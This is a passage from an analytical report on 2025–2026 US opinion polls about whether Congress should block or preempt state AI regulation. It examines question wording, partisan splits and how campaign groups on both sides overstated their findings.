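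Many people could consistently have given the first answer in both polls. The Chamber asked which level of government was best suited to the job, while AIPI and Ball asked what California should do if Congress did nothing. Someone can prefer a national law and still want a state law until there is one. If the two samples were comparable, about a third of those who preferred federal policy did not say that only the federal government should act.

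Question wording and order probably affected these answers too. Bold Decision asked its question immediately after the one about fines and companies leaving California. AIPI and Ball reminded respondents that Congress might not act, which favours the state option, but gave a reason only for the federal option. Neither poll reported an option for regulation by both levels of government.

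## Polls on blocking state AI laws, 2025 and 2026

National polls on preemption began in the week the House passed the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The polling firm Echelon Insights surveyed 1,022 voters from 20 to 22 May 2025 for a group campaigning against the moratorium. On 21 May, Common Sense Media (2025), which campaigns on children's use of media and technology, announced that it was leading a coalition of 77 groups against the moratorium.

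Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) reports that 59% of voters opposed the moratorium and that Republicans opposed it by 50% to 31%. Mahoning Matters' *Trump budget bill would ban AI regulation* reports overall support of 25% and a margin of error of ±3.4 points.

### The 59%, 70% and 81% figures

Echelon also asked for reactions to several arguments against the moratorium, and these drew much more agreement:

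| Item in the Echelon poll | Against preemption | For preemption |
|---|---|---|
| The provision to stop states regulating AI for ten years | 59% | 25% |
| Congress should not prohibit state AI rules, because that could weaken protections for children | 70% | not reported |
| States should have the right to make laws about technology | 77% | 13% |
| AI is exciting but risky, so states should not have to "sit on the sidelines" for a decade | 81% | 11% |
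| Congress should not ban state laws that protect children's safety and privacy online | 81% | 12% |

Fifty-nine percent of voters opposed the moratorium, not 81% as some accounts reported. Both 81% results measured agreement with a statement that either gave a reason to oppose the moratorium or covered only part of what it would do. Someone could want states to protect children online and still want Congress to stop them from regulating how companies build AI models.

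Mentioning children probably raised some of these figures, but it can't explain the whole pattern. The 77% statement and one of the 81% statements don't mention children, while the 70% item does. The format probably mattered too. People tend to agree with statements an interviewer puts to them, especially on subjects they haven't thought about, and the three highest figures all come from such statements.

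Campaigners preferred the larger numbers. Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate* said that voters had serious concerns about the moratorium, then cited the "more than 4 in 5" who agreed about the sidelines. Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Show Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* reports the 59% accurately, as nearly three in five, but under a heading that says voters "overwhelmingly" reject preemption. The consumer group, which opposes preemption, describes its findings as consistent across dozens of polls, but the only poll it lists under preemption is Echelon's.

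### Support for blocking state laws

The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, also opposed the moratorium, but its poll question contained no arguments and did not mention children. On 18 June 2025 YouGov asked 763 people who had voted in 2024 whether they supported or opposed "Congressional legislation that would block states from regulating A.I. for ten years". The institute's *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025) reports that 55% were opposed, 18% were in support and 27% were not sure. Strong opponents made up 36% of the sample and strong supporters 7%.

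YouGov's question described the House version of the proposal. By the time the institute published this result, senators had changed the proposal so that states could regulate AI but would lose access to some federal funding if they did.

The institute polled again in November, when House leaders were considering adding preemption to the annual defense bill. YouGov asked about Congress putting a provision into "a military spending bill that would block states from regulating artificial intelligence". Institute for Family Studies' *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations* (2025) reports that 57% opposed this, 19% supported it and 24% were not sure. The results were close to June's, but the question was different. Respondents in November could have been objecting to blocking state laws, to attaching the idea to a military bill, or to both.

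The Institute for Family Studies claimed that "majorities across parties, ages, and income levels" rejected preemption in November. Its figures support this for age and income but not for party. Only 43% of people who had voted for Donald Trump opposed the provision, while 25% supported it and 32% were unsure. In its press release, the institute avoided this mistake by saying only that opposition crossed party lines.

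Voters under 35 opposed the moratorium by more than seven to one in June and by less than three to one (61% to 22%) in November. Young voters may have changed their minds, but swings like this can easily occur by chance in small subgroups.

A few days after the institute published its November poll, Tavern Research surveyed 2,257 likely voters through web panels for Demand Progress, a campaign group also fighting preemption. The pollster told respondents about a bill in Congress "that would prevent states from passing their own laws regulating artificial intelligence" and asked them to choose between two views. According to Demand Progress's *National AI Toplines* (2025), 52% said states should be allowed to make such laws and 35% said they should not.

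| Poll | All: against blocking / for | Republicans or Trump voters | Democrats or Harris voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echelon, May 2025 | 59% / 25% | 50% / 31% | not reported |
| YouGov, June 2025 | 55% / 18% | 44% / 23% | 65% / 14% |
| YouGov, November 2025 | 57% / 19% | 43% / 25% | 70% / 14% |
| Tavern, November 2025 | 52% / 35% | 47% / 41% | 57% / 30% |

The June breakdown by vote comes from the Institute for Family Studies' press release. Echelon and Tavern break down their results by party, and YouGov by presidential vote.

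Tavern found nearly twice as much support for blocking state laws as YouGov had, although groups on the same side of the argument commissioned both polls. One likely reason is that the polls offered different answers. YouGov's respondents could support or oppose a specific act by Congress, while Tavern's chose a general principle about what states should be allowed to do. Fewer of Tavern's respondents said they were unsure. Tavern's six-point gap among Republicans may be due to chance, since the margin of error on that gap is at least seven points if Republicans made up a third of the sample.

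Republicans' answers also changed when Tavern told them which party was behind the proposal. In a later question, Tavern described Republicans in Congress as arguing that AI progress was essential to national security and that Democrats should not block innovation. It described Democrats as arguing that the defense bill should not carry "unrelated and unpopular provisions". Republican respondents now sided with preemption by 44% to 32%. Party loyalty probably explains part of the change, though the question also introduced national security and the defense bill. Among all respondents, the Democrats' argument led by 48% to 30%, about the same lead as on the earlier question. Of the questions in these polls on blocking state laws, this one came closest to presenting both sides, though telling respondents that a proposal is unpopular is hardly neutral.

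Demand Progress wrongly said in its press release that 79% of "Independent voters" wanted Democratic leaders in Congress to oppose the bill. The toplines show that Tavern asked this question only of people who had identified themselves as Democrats, so the "independents" were a subgroup of them, presumably classified by another measure, such as party registration. There must have been few of them, because including them changed the overall figure by only one point. Demand Progress made the same error for three other questions. Among the independents in the full sample, 54% said states should be allowed to make their own AI laws.

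### A national standard instead of state laws

Supporters of preemption usually describe it as a single national standard rather than as blocking the states, and polls that use their wording produce very different results.

The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 2,065 registered voters on 3 and 4 June 2025 for TechNet, a trade group of technology executives. TechNet's *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025) reports that 71% preferred "a single national development policy around artificial intelligence" and 29% preferred "50 individual states mandating their own development policies". Respondents could not choose both or say they had no opinion. On the previous question, which allowed "no opinion" as an answer, 22% chose it.

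By then respondents had also answered questions about whether China might win the AI race and whether a national standard would let America set standards for the world. Morning Consult followed with nine more items, mostly about how conflicting state laws could harm small companies and national security. One item briefly gave the opposing case, that federal regulation is too slow and states should lead. Asked to choose again, 76% picked the national policy. TechNet put this figure in the headline of its press release and wrote that voters gave this answer "after hearing about options for regulating AI development".

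The extra arguments made little difference, raising support for a national policy by only five points from 71%. When Morning Consult repeated the exercise with 1,978 registered voters from 22 to 24 November, support rose from 71% to 75%, according to TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025). The wording of the two options probably explains most of the support. "A single national development policy" sounds orderly and might not mean regulation. The question does not mention that Congress would stop states from passing laws, and the only alternative it offers is 50 separate policies.

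Tavern polled likely voters on 24 and 25 November, almost the same days, but gave them a different choice. In its poll, 34% wanted a single national standard that states could not add to, and 53% wanted a federal minimum with states free to go further. Republicans preferred the single standard by 46% to 38%, and Democrats preferred the minimum by 61% to 24%.

The two polls conflict less than they seem to. Tavern's two groups add up to 87% who wanted a federal standard of some kind, which is more than TechNet found. TechNet's results also suggest that many people who chose a national policy did not mean to exclude the states. In both surveys, 70% agreed that national standards "can still allow states to address concerns related to their own residents". Tavern's poll also had weaknesses. It asked about the federal minimum after the questions on the fight over the defense bill, and only 1,529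 of the original 2,257 people answered, perhaps because the rest had quit the survey.

Tavern also told respondents that some people argue blocking state regulation would make sense alongside a federal standard with transparency requirements for large AI companies, a trade that supporters of preemption in Congress often propose. Even so, 56% thought states should be able to add rules, while 31% would stop them. Republicans also leaned toward letting states add rules, by 44% to 40%, although they had preferred a single standard in the previous question. Both gaps among Republicans are small, and many of them probably had no settled view.

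In a November poll for TechNet, Morning Consult split its sample to test the wording of a statement. Half read that "individual states" should not be able to control AI development for the whole country, and 64% agreed. The other half read the same statement about "large states like California or Texas", and 60% agreed. The difference is within the margin of error, so naming California and Texas seems not to have mattered much.

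TechNet's summary overstates another result. In the poll, 68% of respondents agreed with a statement that state and local authorities may lack the knowledge to find security vulnerabilities and "should not set national security standards" for AI. TechNet reported this as 68% agreeing that states "should not set security standards", omitting "national". Few people would expect a state to set national security standards.

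In the same Morning Consult survey, 49% said Congress should decide on AI laws and 17% said the president should. President Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws less than three weeks later.

Anthropic sponsored a poll in Massachusetts in 2026, while state legislators were considering a bill that would require major AI developers to write safety frameworks. GBH's *Most Mass. voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate* (2026) reports 75% support for the proposed regulation. This is evidence of support for a state law, but we can't infer from it whether the same voters would object if Congress replaced that law.

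### Polls during the 2026 negotiations

*The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters conducted on 10 and 11 June 2026. Of those surveyed, 16% would bar states from regulating AI, 50% would let states act until Congress passes federal rules, 20% would let states set their own rules indefinitely, and 14% were unsure. Republicans were only slightly more willing than Democrats to bar the states, at 20% to 16%.

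AIPI calls preemption the weakest proposal in its survey and combines the two larger groups to report that 70% want states to keep some authority. But people who would let states act *until* Congress does may accept federal rules replacing state ones afterwards. If so, 66% would accept preemption now or later. The answers are strong evidence against a moratorium that puts nothing in place of state laws, but poor evidence against a bill like the FRONTIER Act, which comes with federal rules. AIPI didn't offer the option that had done best in Tavern's poll, a federal minimum that states could exceed. Representative Lori Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's two sponsors, later proposed this kind of preemption.

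The Tech Oversight Project, a group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, polled the sponsors' constituents. Public Policy Polling interviewed 866 likely voters in Jay Obernolte's California district on 14 and 15 May and 637 in Trahan's Massachusetts district on 19 and 20 May. The group's *Obernolte and Trahan's Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) reports that 56% in Obernolte's district and 63% in Trahan's opposed efforts to "weaken" laws on catastrophic risk from AI. Opposition to weakening laws on chatbots was 58% and 71%, respectively.

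Few people want to weaken a safety law, so it is surprising that opposition was not higher. Supporters and critics also disagree about whether the bill would weaken protection. Obernolte and Trahan said they were replacing a patchwork of state laws with national rules, and the version they introduced in July would leave state laws protecting minors in force. Before then, the Tech Oversight Project had warned that companies would exploit vague wording to argue that chatbot and child-safety laws were really rules on model development. Voters might reasonably share that worry, but the poll can't show whether they do, because its question assumes the bill would weaken protection.

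### Which level of government should regulate AI

Voters can want federal regulation without wanting to block state regulation, but campaigners on both sides have conflated the two. In arguing against the moratorium, Common Sense Media cited a finding that 73% of voters wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI. Those voters would presumably dislike a freeze on state laws, but many might accept a federal law that overrides state rules on only one subject, such as audits of the largest models.

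Pollsters with no evident stake in preemption have also asked which level of government should lead on regulating AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 adults from 17 February to 20 March 2026, using a panel recruited by random sampling. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 52% thought the federal government should take the lead, 15% said state governments and 33% were not sure. Democrats chose the federal government over the states by 57% to 15%, and Republicans by 47% to 15%.

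The Annenberg result is almost the reverse of one from Echelon's poll, in which 53% trusted state and local leaders more to "regulate AI appropriately" and 15% trusted federal lawmakers more. Both results can be right because the questions differ, and someone can think a national problem needs a national law but have little faith in the people who would write it. The Annenberg question is better evidence of who people think should lead, but it is weak evidence of their views on preemption, because the federal government can lead without blocking state laws.

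Fox News polled 1,002 registered voters, drawn from a national voter file, between 15 and 18 May 2026. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reported that 54% thought the technology industry should have a great deal of responsibility for regulating AI, 51% said the same of the federal government and 39% of state governments. Respondents rated each institution separately and could choose more than one, so the federal government's 12-point lead over the states doesn't show that anyone wanted the states excluded.

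Neither Annenberg nor Fox News reported a question on whether Congress should override state AI laws. The most direct evidence still comes from polls by groups involved in the dispute.

### How much voters know and care

Few voters are likely to have followed these proposals closely. The Institute for Family Studies itself wrote that Americans were unaware of the moratorium when the House passed it. That helps explain why a quarter of YouGov's respondents were not sure, and why polls can seem to show the public opposing "blocking states" by three to one but supporting "a single national policy" by more than two to one.

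Supporters of preemption could fairly object that YouGov and Echelon described what states would lose but not the reasons for a national standard. But "block" accurately described the 2025 moratorium, which had no federal rules to replace the state ones. For later bills that do include federal rules, "block" describes only part of what would happen.

Low awareness also makes it risky to infer from these results that members of Congress would lose votes over preemption. When Tavern asked voters how they would react if their member supported a bill blocking state AI laws, 46% said they would be less likely to vote for the member and 30% said more likely. Among Republicans, 40% said less likely and 35% more likely. As with AIPI's similar question about SB 1047, these figures probably overstate the effect on votes.

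In a September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered voters, AI came last of 13 issues they said they cared about (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*). The poll was for a new organisation founded by Alex Bores, a New York politician whom the AI industry had campaigned against in his unsuccessful run for Congress. Bores wanted the Democratic Party to unite around a position on AI (Gioino, 2026, *Give the American people a say in how AI develops*). He had good reason to hope AI would rank higher, which makes the result more believable.

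AI's low rank against 12 other issues is compatible with the Fox News poll, in which 77% called federal action on AI extremely or very urgent. Fox News asked about AI by itself, so respondents didn't have to choose between it and other issues. People can rank AI low and still sincerely oppose blocking state laws, but a member of Congress who voted for preemption would probably lose far fewer votes over it than the 46% in Tavern's poll suggests.
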